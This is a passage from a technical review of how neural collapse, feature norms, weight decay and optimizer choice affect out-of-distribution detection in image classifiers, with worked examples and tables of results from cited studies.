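| Handwritten digits | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| Clothing pictures | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

To test whether the norm triggers collapse, Rupa changed it directly. At the end of the cross-entropy phase, three copies of the five-layer network continued training. One was unchanged and had a norm of about 16. The other two had the weights of the last hidden layer multiplied by 0.3 or 3, which gave norms of about 5 and 49. All three norms fell to between 1.05 and 1.10, and the networks collapsed at about the same time. Training therefore settles at the norm seen at onset, and reaching that norm early does not bring on collapse.

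A short calculation shows why the value is close to 1. At full collapse, let p be the logit of the correct class. With equal spacing, every other logit is −p/(C−1), and the squared error is (p − 1)² + p²/(C−1). This is smallest at p = (C−1)/C, which is 0.9 for ten classes. If the weight vector and the feature vector have equal lengths, each length is √0.9, or about 0.95. Squared error therefore has an optimal logit size, while cross-entropy without weight decay keeps falling as the logits grow once the training images are correctly classified. The calculation ignores the architecture, so it can't explain the value of 5.87 for the ResNet-20 on digits.

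Cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse in this setting. The five-layer network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly from epoch 20 to epoch 600, but its within-class variation never fell below 7.6% of the between-class variation. The feature norm stayed between 11 and 25. A network can evidently spend a long time in the terminal phase without collapsing. Papyan and colleagues did observe collapse with cross-entropy, but they used a different optimizer and chose among many learning rates.

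The falling norm contrasts with the experiments of Vaze and colleagues, in which the mean norm of familiar test images grew throughout 200 epochs of cross-entropy training. Rupa measured only training images, so we don't know how the norm gap changed. If unfamiliar vectors shrank by the same factor, the absolute gap would almost vanish but the AUROC would stay the same.

### Do unfamiliar features become orthogonal to the classes?

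Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth property of collapse, which concerns unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that as training continues, the mean feature vector of the unfamiliar inputs becomes orthogonal to the mean of every known class:

cos(μ_c, μ_unfamiliar) → 0 for every class c

A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps, and both networks were saved at regular intervals. At each saved point, the absolute cosine was averaged over the ten classes, with CIFAR-100 images and images of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. The average moved towards zero in both networks as training continued.

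The features of a ResNet-18 are never negative, because they are averages of ReLU outputs. Two such feature vectors are orthogonal only if no feature is active in both. A cosine near zero therefore means the unfamiliar images activate few of the features used to recognize the known classes. This is close to the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer.

However, the property describes only the mean of the unfamiliar inputs, while a detector has to classify each input separately. Suppose the first two dimensions span the class subspace, and two unfamiliar images have the vectors (3, 0, 5) and (−3, 0, 5). Their mean, (0, 0, 5), is orthogonal to the class subspace, but each image has a component of length 3 inside it. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the mean.

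#### A score based on the class subspace

Their detector, NECO, measures how much of a feature vector lies in the class subspace:

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Here P projects the vector onto the main directions of variation in the training features, which at full collapse are the directions of the class subspace. The score is 1 if the vector lies entirely in the span of these directions and 0 if it is orthogonal to that span.

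The example below has three classes. Their weight vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in the first two of four dimensions. The global mean is zero. The familiar input has the vector (9, 1, 2, 1), unfamiliar input A has (2, 1, 9, 5), and unfamiliar input B has (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

| Input | Full norm | Projected norm | NECO ratio | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.3 | 9.1 | 0.97 | 9.0 |
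| Unfamiliar A | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 2.5 |

Input A has a longer vector than the familiar input, so the full norm misses it. Most of that length lies outside the class subspace, so the projected norm, the ratio and the largest logit all detect it. Input B has a short vector that points in a familiar direction. The ratio misses it because dividing by the full norm removes the information about length, but the other three scores detect it. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues restore the information about length by multiplying the ratio by the largest logit.

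Their results on ImageNet, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, show how much this factor contributes:

| Network | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | MLS | 0.930 | 33.1% |
| | NECO ratio alone | 0.915 | 33.8% |
| | NECO ratio × largest logit | 0.941 | 27.5% |
| SwinV2, another transformer | MLS | 0.768 | 67.2% |
| | NECO ratio alone | 0.783 | 62.4% |
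| | NECO ratio × largest logit | 0.806 | 59.2% |

The ratio alone does slightly worse than MLS in the first network and slightly better in the second. Their product beats both in each network, so the subspace adds information to the logit. However, these figures are somewhat inflated because Ben Ammar and colleagues used the detection results to choose the number of projection directions separately for each set of unfamiliar images. They report that performance is fairly stable once the number is large enough.

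The benefit also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO had an AUROC of 0.886 on house numbers, compared with 0.772 for MLS. On CIFAR-10 images, which look much more like the training data, NECO had 0.703 and MLS had 0.754. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested NECO on an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, where its average AUROC was 0.750, about the same as MSP at 0.754 and below MLS at 0.804. NECO reached 0.957 on pictures of textures, where MSP had 0.804, but only 0.694 on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, where MSP had 0.883. Inputs that share features with the known classes probably keep much of their length inside the class subspace.

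#### Evidence against orthogonality

In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined a CIFAR-10 network that had also trained on a set of unfamiliar images, with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly across the classes for those images. They plotted its features for images of house numbers along the weight vectors of two classes and the main direction of the unfamiliar features. The house-number features moved away from the familiar ones but still lay almost in the same subspace.

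Wu and colleagues pushed unfamiliar features out of the dimensions spanned by the weight vectors by adding a loss equal to the average absolute cosine between each unfamiliar training image's features and those vectors. The features of the house-number images then moved into other dimensions. The full method also pulled familiar features towards their weight vectors. On CIFAR-100, it had an average FPR95 of 29.6%, about 8 points lower than training with even probabilities alone.

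The plot shows only two classes of one network, which wasn't trained in the ordinary way, so it doesn't refute the measurements of Ben Ammar and colleagues. But it shows that unfamiliar features can stay in the class subspace even when training explicitly lowers the network's confidence in unfamiliar images. The four properties don't imply that these features should leave the subspace. The part of a feature vector outside the subspace doesn't help reduce cross-entropy, and weight decay tends to shrink that part in the training features, but neither cross-entropy nor weight decay acts directly on unfamiliar images.

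### Does more collapse improve detection?

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) give the main evidence that stronger neural collapse helps networks detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other image collections, measuring familiarity with the energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is close to the largest logit when one logit dominates. They measured collapse as the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse. Across the layers of one network, VGG17, stronger collapse went with fewer detection errors (correlation 0.77). Deeper layers usually collapse more and also hold more information about the classes, so this correlation alone can't show that collapse is the cause.

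They therefore also changed the amount of collapse. Before the classifier, they added two layers with fixed weights arranged to produce equal spacing, and scaled the output of these layers to length 1, which also speeds up collapse. In the earlier layers they used a penalty that keeps features apart, and they replaced batch normalization.

| Network | Collapse measure, ordinary | FPR95, ordinary | Collapse measure, modified | FPR95, modified |
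|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766 | 94.9% | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | 1.11 | 97.4% | 0.341 | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 2.467 | 90.2% | 2.748 | 83.2% |

Detection improved in all three networks, including the vision transformer, whose collapse got slightly weaker. Other versions of VGG17 also break the pattern. With one fixed layer instead of two, collapse was slightly stronger, at 0.375, but the FPR95 was 87.4%. With wider fixed layers, collapse was stronger still, at 0.320, and the FPR95 was 69.7%. Collapse therefore predicts detection poorly when the network's design also changes.

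A norm gap in the last layer can't explain the modified networks' improvement, because the normalization gives every feature vector the same length, so the scores depend only on direction. If collapse helped, it did so by making the directions of familiar inputs more distinct from those of unfamiliar ones.

The drawback is that the more collapsed features are less useful for new tasks. To measure this, Harun and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features to recognize the classes of the eight other collections. In the modified VGG17, the average error was 66.4% for features from the fixed layers and 41.9% for the less collapsed features just before them. Collapse discards differences within a class that a new task might need.

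Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that forcing classes to be compact can also hurt detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss that pulls the features of each class together. CenterLoss raised accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. AUROC fell on all three kinds of unfamiliar input (house numbers, CIFAR-100 images and random noise). Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the pattern of variation that the detector uses to measure distance.

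The difference of 0.012 comes from one run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so chance could explain much of the difference. The detector also trained on some house numbers. It scaled the features to length 1 before measuring distances, so the result concerns the shape of the clusters and does not bear directly on the feature norm.

Peng and colleagues offer a different reason why collapse might hurt some detectors. Once most of the variation lies in the class subspace, an unusual component outside it hardly changes the distance between two feature vectors. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a detector that uses the distance to nearby training features accepted 31.3% of handwritten digits at the usual threshold. Measuring distances inside and outside the subspace separately and putting them on the same scale reduced this to 2.3%. MLS accepted 0.01%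 of the digits without this correction, so the problem lies in the distance score and not in the network's features as a whole.

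## What weight decay does to the two norms

The growth laws in the earlier sections leave out weight decay, which most training recipes use. For familiar inputs, weight decay shrinks the weights while the loss pushes the logits up, and the two effects balance at a finite logit size. The effect on unfamiliar inputs is harder to work out, because they don't contribute to the loss.

### A finite scale for familiar inputs

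A common simplified model treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, which training can adjust directly without going through the earlier layers. Suppose there are K classes with equal numbers of images, and neural collapse is complete. The correct class then has a logit of s, and each other class has −s/(K−1). The difference between them is sK/(K−1), so the cross-entropy loss for each image is

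log(1 + (K−1) exp(−sK/(K−1)))

Let every weight vector have length a and every feature vector length b, and let λ_W and λ_H be the decay strengths for weights and features. The two vectors point the same way, so s = ab. Weight decay adds a penalty of ½(Kλ_W a² + λ_H b²). For a given s, this penalty is smallest when its two terms are equal, and its value is then λ's, where λ' = √(Kλ_Wλ_H) is the combined decay. Training therefore minimizes

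log(1 + (K−1) exp(−sK/(K−1))) + λ's

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = λ'(K−1)/K, where p is the probability of the correct class. The decay strength thus fixes how much probability remains for the wrong classes, and the logit scale follows from it:

s = ((K−1)/K) × log((K−1) p/(1−p))

The table gives the solution for ten classes. The last column assumes Kλ_W = λ_H, which gives the weight and feature vectors the same length, √s.

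| Combined decay λ' | Probability left for wrong classes | Logit scale s | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009% | 10.4 | 3.2 |

Each tenfold cut in decay adds only about 2.1 (0.9 times the natural logarithm of ten) to the logit scale. A thousandfold cut raises the feature norm by about 60%. As decay increases, the best scale falls to zero at λ' = 1, and with any stronger decay the network does best by giving every class the same probability.

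The feature norm also depends on how the decay is split. Starting from λ' = 0.001, making the decay on the classifier's weights 16 times as strong raises the combined decay fourfold and lowers the logit scale from 8.3 to 7.0. But the feature norm rises from 2.9 to 5.3, because shorter weight vectors need longer feature vectors to produce the same logits. Stronger decay can therefore lengthen feature vectors if it acts mainly on the last layer.

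In a real network, weight decay acts on the weights of every layer and not on the features themselves. For a homogeneous network with L layers and weight vector θ, the same kind of calculation gives the balance condition

s (1 − p) K/(K−1) = λ‖θ‖²/L

The weight norm ‖θ‖ changes slowly because the logits grow as its L-th power. The leftover probability is therefore still roughly proportional to λ, and the logit scale still changes roughly with the logarithm of λ.

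Training may also end before the logits reach this scale. With λ' = 0.001, the margin between the correct logit and the others is 9.2 at the balance point. Under the earlier growth law for training without decay, the margin takes 10,000 units of time to reach 9.2.

The logarithm comes from cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the logits grow. With squared error, which gives the logits a target value, Rupa found that the feature norm at the onset of collapse stayed between 0.98 and 1.08 as λ increased from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Setting λ to 0.0005 prevented collapse.

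### A theorem about unfamiliar inputs

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, studied networks that learn one set of classes after another and forget the earlier ones. They hypothesize that a network treats a forgotten class like one it has never seen, so one theory can cover both.

To check this, they split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of classes and trained a ResNet on one group at a time, without showing it images from earlier groups again. They projected the centred mean of each class onto the class subspace of the current group. Shortly after training moved on to a new group, the projections of the earlier classes shrank to nearly zero, as short as those of classes the network had not yet seen.

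The theorem concerns the late part of training, once each classifier weight vector points along its centred class mean. It defines a class as unfamiliar if the average of its feature vectors is orthogonal to the class subspace. For such a class, the mean feature vector at step t is

μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × μ_outside(t₀)

where t₀ is the step at which alignment sets in, η is the learning rate, and μ_outside is the part of the mean outside the class subspace. The variance of the feature vectors around this mean has two parts. One is proportional to β, the squared length of the centred class means of the training data. The other shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^(2(t − t₀)).

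After alignment, the classifier's weight vectors all lie in the class subspace, so changing a feature vector outside that subspace changes neither the logits nor the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that the loss stops changing the part of the feature vector outside the subspace. Only weight decay then acts on that part, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step.

With a learning rate of 0.1, 391 steps per epoch and no momentum, the outside part halves every 177 epochs at λ = 0.0001 and every 35 epochs at λ = 0.0005.

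If this is right, weight decay would help the feature norm score where it was weakest. In the earlier example, where the class subspace is the first two of four dimensions, the familiar input (9, 1, 2, 1) has a norm of 9.3 and the unfamiliar input (2, 1, 9, 5) has a norm of 10.5. After two half-lives, the parts outside the subspace have shrunk to a quarter of their original size, and the norms are 9.1 and 3.4. The feature norm now ranks the two inputs correctly. The maximum logit score doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the parts outside the subspace.

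### A mean near the origin does not make every vector short

By the theorem, the mean feature of the unfamiliar inputs approaches the origin in the long run, but a detector scores each image separately. The average squared norm of a group of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. Even when the mean reaches zero, the variance inside the class subspace remains, and its size depends on the scale of the familiar features.

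Lanzillotta and colleagues show that, under neural collapse, a class meets their definition of unfamiliar exactly when the network's average output for that class favors none of the known classes. But the average can favor no class even if every prediction is confident. Suppose a network assigns a tenth of the unfamiliar images to each of ten classes and gives each image the same feature vector as the training images in that class. If the global mean is zero, the mean of the unfamiliar features is also zero, so the definition holds and the mean is already where the theorem predicts. Yet the unfamiliar images have the same norms as the familiar ones, and every score has an AUROC of 0.5.

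The link between the variance and β is also partly an assumption. We can write the inside part of an unfamiliar feature vector as a weighted sum of the centred class means. The proof assumes that the covariance of these weights is constant over time. Doubling the class means then doubles the inside part of every unfamiliar vector in the group. This uniform growth widens the norm gap without changing the ranking. Detection depends on whether training also shrinks the weights, which would pull unfamiliar images in relative to familiar ones, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

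### A gap in the proof

Even if changes outside the subspace do not affect the loss, minimizing the loss can still change the part outside the subspace when one weight affects both parts. For example, a very small network can take a single number x as input, which is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and use one weight u to produce two ReLU features, max(0, ux) and max(0, −ux).

With u = 4, the two classes have feature vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4). The global mean is (2, 2), and the centred class means are (2, −2) and (−2, 2). If the classifier's weight vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), they are aligned with the centred means, and all four properties of neural collapse hold. The global mean lies entirely outside the class subspace. A larger u lowers the loss, so a gradient step might raise it from 4 to 5. The global mean then becomes (2.5, 2.5), so the loss alone has lengthened the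 outside part by 25%. When weight decay eventually stops the growth of u, the outside part settles at a positive length.

The proof also reasons about training images and then applies the result to unfamiliar ones. In Huang and colleagues' formula from the earlier section, the training gradients gₘ move the feature vector of any image x, weighted by the similarity K(x, xₘ). After alignment, every gₘ lies in the class subspace. If K is a single number for each pair of images, the movement of any image's feature vector also stays in the subspace, and the argument holds for unfamiliar inputs. In general, though, K is a matrix that can turn gₘ out of the subspace. In the small network, it does this even for training images, turning the direction (1, −1) into (1, 0) for those of the first class.

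In networks with ReLU features, such as ResNets, the two halves of the theorem also cannot both hold in the long run. These features are never negative, so the average of a feature over many images can approach zero only if its value is near zero for almost every image. If the mean of the unfamiliar inputs went to the origin, nearly all their feature vectors would shrink toward zero, and the spread proportional to β could not persist.

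The outside part of unfamiliar features can still shrink in practice. Weight decay pulls on it, and Ben Ammar and colleagues measured unfamiliar means turning away from the class means during training. The proof also does not establish that the loss has no effect on the outside part.

### How fast weight decay could act

The rate of 1 − ηλ per step rests on another approximation. Lanzillotta and colleagues estimate how the features respond to shrinking weights by setting φ ≈ Jθ, where φ is the feature vector, θ is the vector of all the weights, and J holds the derivatives of φ with respect to θ. For a homogeneous feature map with L layers, the exact relation is Jθ = Lφ, because multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ multiplies the features by (1 − ηλ)^L. Weight decay therefore shrinks the features L times as fast as in the theorem. With ten layers, the half-lives fall from 177 and 35 epochs to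 about 18 and 3.5.

Momentum also speeds up the decay. It carries part of each update into the following steps, so a momentum of 0.9 eventually multiplies the effect of each gradient by ten. If the decay term passes through the momentum, as in standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the half-lives again fall tenfold.

Learning-rate cuts have the opposite effect, since the decay per step is proportional to η. The recipe of Wei and colleagues cuts the rate tenfold at epochs 80 and 140. If alignment sets in at epoch 80, the outside part shrinks by only about 12% over the remaining 120 epochs at the theorem's rate. Momentum of 0.9 raises this to about 72%. Most of the decay in such a run happens before the theorem's conditions apply.

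The same calculation applies to the experiments of Lanzillotta and colleagues. Their ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, split into ten groups of 5,000 images, at a constant learning rate of 0.1 with λ = 0.0001. With a batch size of 64, 200 epochs on one group take about 15,600 steps. At the theorem's rate, without momentum, the outside part would shrink by about 14% over those steps.

#### Batch normalization

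With batch normalization, only the gains and offsets of the last normalization layer set the length of the feature vector. Multiplying them by 1 − ηλ shrinks the features by the same factor, however many layers come before. The theorem's rate is therefore about right for a normalized network, but for a different reason than the one in the proof. Some training recipes exempt gains and offsets from weight decay, and in those, weight decay does not directly shrink the features.

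A gain also multiplies a whole channel, which becomes one entry of the feature vector. The outside part is usually spread across many channels that also contribute to the logits, so weight decay on the gains shrinks it together with the part that affects the logits, and the loss pushes the useful channels back up. The outside part can disappear only if the earlier layers learn to stop producing it.

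Weight decay on the convolution weights still has an indirect effect. Smaller weights get larger gradients, so each step changes their direction more. Decay therefore keeps the earlier layers changing late in training, which could help or harm the separation of unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

#### Low-rank weights

Weight decay might shorten unfamiliar vectors in another way. A weight matrix stretches each of a set of input directions by a factor called a singular value. Weight decay shrinks all the singular values in proportion, but the loss restores only those that help with the training images, so the others keep shrinking. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models, weight decay concentrates the weight matrices on fewer directions as well as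 reducing their norm.

Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 5 and another by 2, and only the first matters for the training classes. If decay lowers the second singular value to 0.5 while the loss holds the first at 5, the output for an unfamiliar image that varies mostly along the second direction shrinks to a quarter of its length, and the output for familiar images doesn't change. This improves the ranking, unlike a uniform change of scale. The benefit is smaller for unfamiliar images that share their main directions with the training classes, such as a new breed of dog. Yunis examined the weights and the behavior of networks on their own tasks, so whether the effect widens the norm gap in an image classifier remains untested.

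### Experiments that vary the decay strength

Only a few controlled experiments vary weight decay and then measure detection. Vaze and colleagues trained their VGG32 network on six CIFAR-10 classes at four decay strengths and recorded the final results:

| Weight decay λ | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.98% | 0.891 |
| 0.0001 | 95.95% | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 94.60% | 0.877 |
| 0.01 | 29.80% | 0.498 |

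Detection worked almost as well without weight decay as with the best setting, so decay is not needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. At λ = 0.01 the network barely learned to classify, and its AUROC was at chance. This resembles the simplified model, in which strong enough decay makes the best logit scale zero, although λ and λ' are not the same quantity.

The four settings rank in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC, so the table does not show whether decay affects detection directly or through accuracy. Apart from the failed run, the differences are also small, and the table gives only one run per setting. The AUROC difference between no decay and λ = 0.0001 is 0.004, well below the standard deviation of 0.013 that Vaze and colleagues found for the MSP baseline across different choices of the known classes in their main CIFAR-10 experiments.

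*Unleashing Mask* (2023) tests a range of higher weight decay strengths as part of a comparison of ways to prevent overfitting, using DenseNet-101 models trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives results for the energy score and for ODIN, which slightly alters the image, divides the logits by a large constant, and uses the largest softmax output as its score.

| Weight decay λ | Accuracy | Energy AUROC | Energy FPR95 | ODIN AUROC |
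|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline recipe | 93.67% | 0.927 | 38.3% | 0.917 |
| 0.001 | 94.26% | 0.907 | 47.4% | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 92.07% | 0.909 | 47.6% | 0.908 |
| 0.1 | 88.53% | 0.868 | 65.1% | 0.866 |

The baseline recipe also uses weight decay, so the table has no comparison with a network trained without it. All three alternative settings detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the baseline. At λ = 0.001, the network was slightly more accurate than the baseline, but its FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the usual threshold, was 9 percentage points higher. Accuracy and detection moved in opposite directions, unlike in the experiment of Vaze and colleagues. The relation was not linear either, since FPR95 was almost the same at 0.001 and 0.01 although accuracy differed by more than 2 points.

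The energy score and ODIN both depend on the logits, and *Unleashing Mask* gives no feature norms for these runs. We therefore can't tell from the sweep whether the norm gap shrank, the spread of norms grew, or the feature directions changed.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured norms on forgotten classes but did not compute a detection score. After training on the last group of classes, they compared networks with different decay strengths and different numbers of stored images from earlier groups. Overall, stronger decay gave smaller norms and less variation within classes. This is consistent with a finite norm scale that falls as decay rises, but if the norms and their spread shrink together, the ranking of inputs could stay the same.

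Lanzillotta and colleagues found that when each new group of classes brought new weight vectors, the class means grew longer from group to group. They suspected this happened because the new vectors started out shorter than the trained ones. Starting them at the same length stopped the growth at every decay strength they tried, but hardly changed test accuracy or forgetting.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also draw a conclusion about telling two unfamiliar classes apart, which is a different task from detection. Decay erases the difference between two such classes if it lies entirely outside the class subspace. But decay also helps by keeping β from growing, because the variance proportional to β is noise for this task. They therefore describe decay as both erasing and indirectly preserving what a network knows about its earlier classes. A detector that only separates unfamiliar from familiar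 inputs can benefit from the erasure, since it doesn't need to know which new class an image belongs to.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

The same λ has different effects in different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Coupled decay adds λ times each weight to the gradient before the optimizer processes it. Decoupled decay multiplies each weight directly by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, without changing the gradient. The two are identical in plain gradient descent. With momentum they differ in strength, because momentum accumulates only the coupled term over the steps.

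The difference is larger in Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so weights with small gradients still change substantially. Adam uses coupled decay, and its variant AdamW uses decoupled decay. An extreme version of Adam keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by exactly η at each step.

Suppose λ = 0.0005, a weight equals 2, and the loss pushes it upward with a gradient of size 0.05. The coupled decay term is 0.001, which is too small to change the sign of the total gradient, so the weight rises by η, as it would without decay. Once training has reduced the loss gradient below 0.001, the sign flips and the weight falls by η. The weight therefore settles where the loss gradient and the decay term are equal in size, as it does under plain gradient descent.

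With decoupled decay, each step raises the weight by η however small the loss gradient becomes, while decay subtracts only ηλ times the weight. These balance when the weight reaches 1/λ, which is 2,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, getting near this value takes about 2 million steps, or over 5,000 epochs of 391 steps, so in this simplified setting the weights are still growing when any normal training run ends. The logarithmic law for the logit scale doesn't apply, because it depends on steps that shrink as the loss gradient fades.

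*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can determine whether collapse occurs. The argument uses the sum of the classifier's weight vectors over all classes, which must be zero in a fully collapsed network because the vectors are equally spaced.

Under SGD, the loss never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. For one image, the gradient for the weight vector of class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ)h, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each add up to 1, so the gradients cancel across classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that either form of weight decay makes the sum fall exponentially to zero. Without decay, it stays at its initial value. The argument is similar to the one behind the theorem on unfamiliar inputs, but here the cancellation is exact and the proof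 needs no assumption about how the features respond.

With ten classes, a gradient step raises the weight of the correct class and lowers the other nine by smaller amounts, so the changes cancel in the sum. Sign descent makes every change the same size, so the sum moves by 1 − 9 = −8 at each step. Zhao and colleagues prove that with decoupled decay, the sum then approaches a nonzero limit proportional to (K−2)/λ. With coupled decay, it grows at first but returns to zero under a suitable schedule of learning-rate cuts. Both proofs hold the features fixed in their collapsed positions and train only the classifier.

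To test this in real networks, they trained over 3,900 models. The main set covered two architectures, three image datasets and six optimizers, with varied learning rates, momentum and decay strengths. For each of four optimizers, the table shows the best-aligned run among those that reached at least 99% training accuracy. Lower values mean stronger collapse in every column.

| Optimizer | Form of decay | Sum of weight vectors | Variation within classes | Misalignment of weights and class means |
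|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

With AdamW, the features of each class clustered as tightly as with any other optimizer, but the classifier's weight vectors did not line up with the class means. Features can therefore collapse without the classifier aligning with them. With SGD, the form of weight decay made little difference when the settings were well chosen.

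In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the total decay at 0.0005 and moved it gradually from the decoupled to the coupled form in a ResNet9 trained on handwritten digits. Alignment and equal spacing improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Momentum also affected collapse. Two SGD runs with λ = 0.005 and momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but very different degrees of collapse. A network's accuracy and loss therefore do not measure how closely its features follow the collapsed pattern.

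The theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues applies only from the moment of alignment, which networks trained with AdamW may never reach. They trained their own vision transformer with AdamW. If the weight vectors don't span the class subspace, the loss still depends on some of the features outside it, so decay is not the only force there.

Zhao and colleagues measured collapse and accuracy on the training classes, not the norms of unfamiliar inputs. A poorly aligned classifier could affect MLS more than it affects the feature norm, since the logit depends on the angle between a feature vector and a weight vector. Testing this would take a sweep that trains the same network with coupled and decoupled decay and records MLS and the feature norm on the same unfamiliar images.

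## Training longer: when it helps detection and when it stops helping

Feature norms can keep growing long after a network classifies its training images correctly, but a wider norm gap may leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, so only experiments can show whether the extra epochs improve detection. The experimental results seem to conflict. Networks trained with longer recipes usually detect unknown classes better, but researchers who tested a single network repeatedly during training often found that detection peaked early and then got worse.

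### Longer recipes on TinyImageNet

The main evidence that longer training helps detection comes from Vaze and colleagues. They trained their VGG32 network on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and used the other 180 as unknowns. The table shows how accuracy and the AUROC of the maximum logit score (MLS) changed as they improved the training recipe, averaged over five choices of the known classes.

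| Epochs | Learning-rate schedule | Augmentation | Additions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Step | Random crops | None | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 | Cosine | Random crops | None | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| 200 | Cosine | CutOut | None | 77.6% | 0.754 |
| 200 | Cosine | RandAugment | None | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 | Cosine, two restarts | RandAugment | None | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| 600 | Cosine, two restarts | RandAugment | Warm-up | 82.5% | 0.784 |
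| 600 | Cosine, two restarts | RandAugment | Warm-up, label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| 600 | Cosine, two restarts | RandAugment | Warm-up, label smoothing, ensemble | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first 20 epochs. A step schedule then cuts the rate abruptly a few times, while a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly towards zero. A restart returns it to its starting value. CutOut hides a patch of each training image, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class below 1 and shares the difference among the classes. The ensemble combines five networks.

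Accuracy and AUROC both rise from 100 to 200 to 600 epochs, but the extra epochs account for only part of the rise. The first two rows differ in both schedule and number of epochs, so either or both could explain the gain of 13.4 points in accuracy and 0.052 in AUROC. The fourth and fifth rows are the cleanest comparison because both use RandAugment with nothing added. Between them, going from 200 to 600 epochs raised accuracy by 2.7 points and AUROC by 0.016.

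That AUROC gain is about as large as the standard deviation across the five choices of known classes, which was 0.014 for the MSP baseline. Each row uses the same five choices, so much of this variation should cancel when comparing rows, but the table does not give the differences for each choice.

Label smoothing raised AUROC by 0.046 with no extra epochs, almost three times the gain from the 400 additional epochs. It raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. Warm-up alone made almost no difference.

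Very short training seems to hurt detection. Most earlier papers quoted an AUROC of 0.577 for the MSP baseline on this test, which Vaze and colleagues trace to networks trained for only 30 epochs. Their own network, also scored with MSP, reached 0.689 after 100 epochs.

### Detection can peak before training ends

*Unleashing Mask* trained a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. Throughout training, it measured the FPR95 of the energy score on three collections of unfamiliar images.

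The network was detecting unfamiliar images well by about epoch 60, but after that its detection got worse, with FPR95 rising. Test loss on CIFAR-10, the network's own task, was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which test loss rises while training loss falls.

The researchers found a middle stage of training that was better for detection under all four learning-rate schedules they tried: a cosine curve, a mostly linear decline, small cuts every 10 epochs, and tenfold cuts every 30 epochs. It also appeared in a second architecture, a wide ResNet, and in networks trained on CIFAR-100. They conclude that such a stage always exists, which is a strong claim to make from two architectures and two small-image datasets.

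Stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy does not reliably find this stage. For the DenseNet, it lowered FPR95 only from 38.3% to 37.8%. For the wide ResNet, it raised FPR95 from 58.5% to 67.6%, although AUROC improved from 0.877 to 0.881.

Other remedies for overfitting had opposite effects in the two networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, raised the DenseNet's FPR95 from 38.3% to 51.2% at a rate of 0.3 but lowered the wide ResNet's from 58.5% to 52.2%. A weight decay of 0.01 also lowered the wide ResNet's FPR95, to 50.2%, but made the DenseNet worse.

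### Do atypical training images cause the decline?

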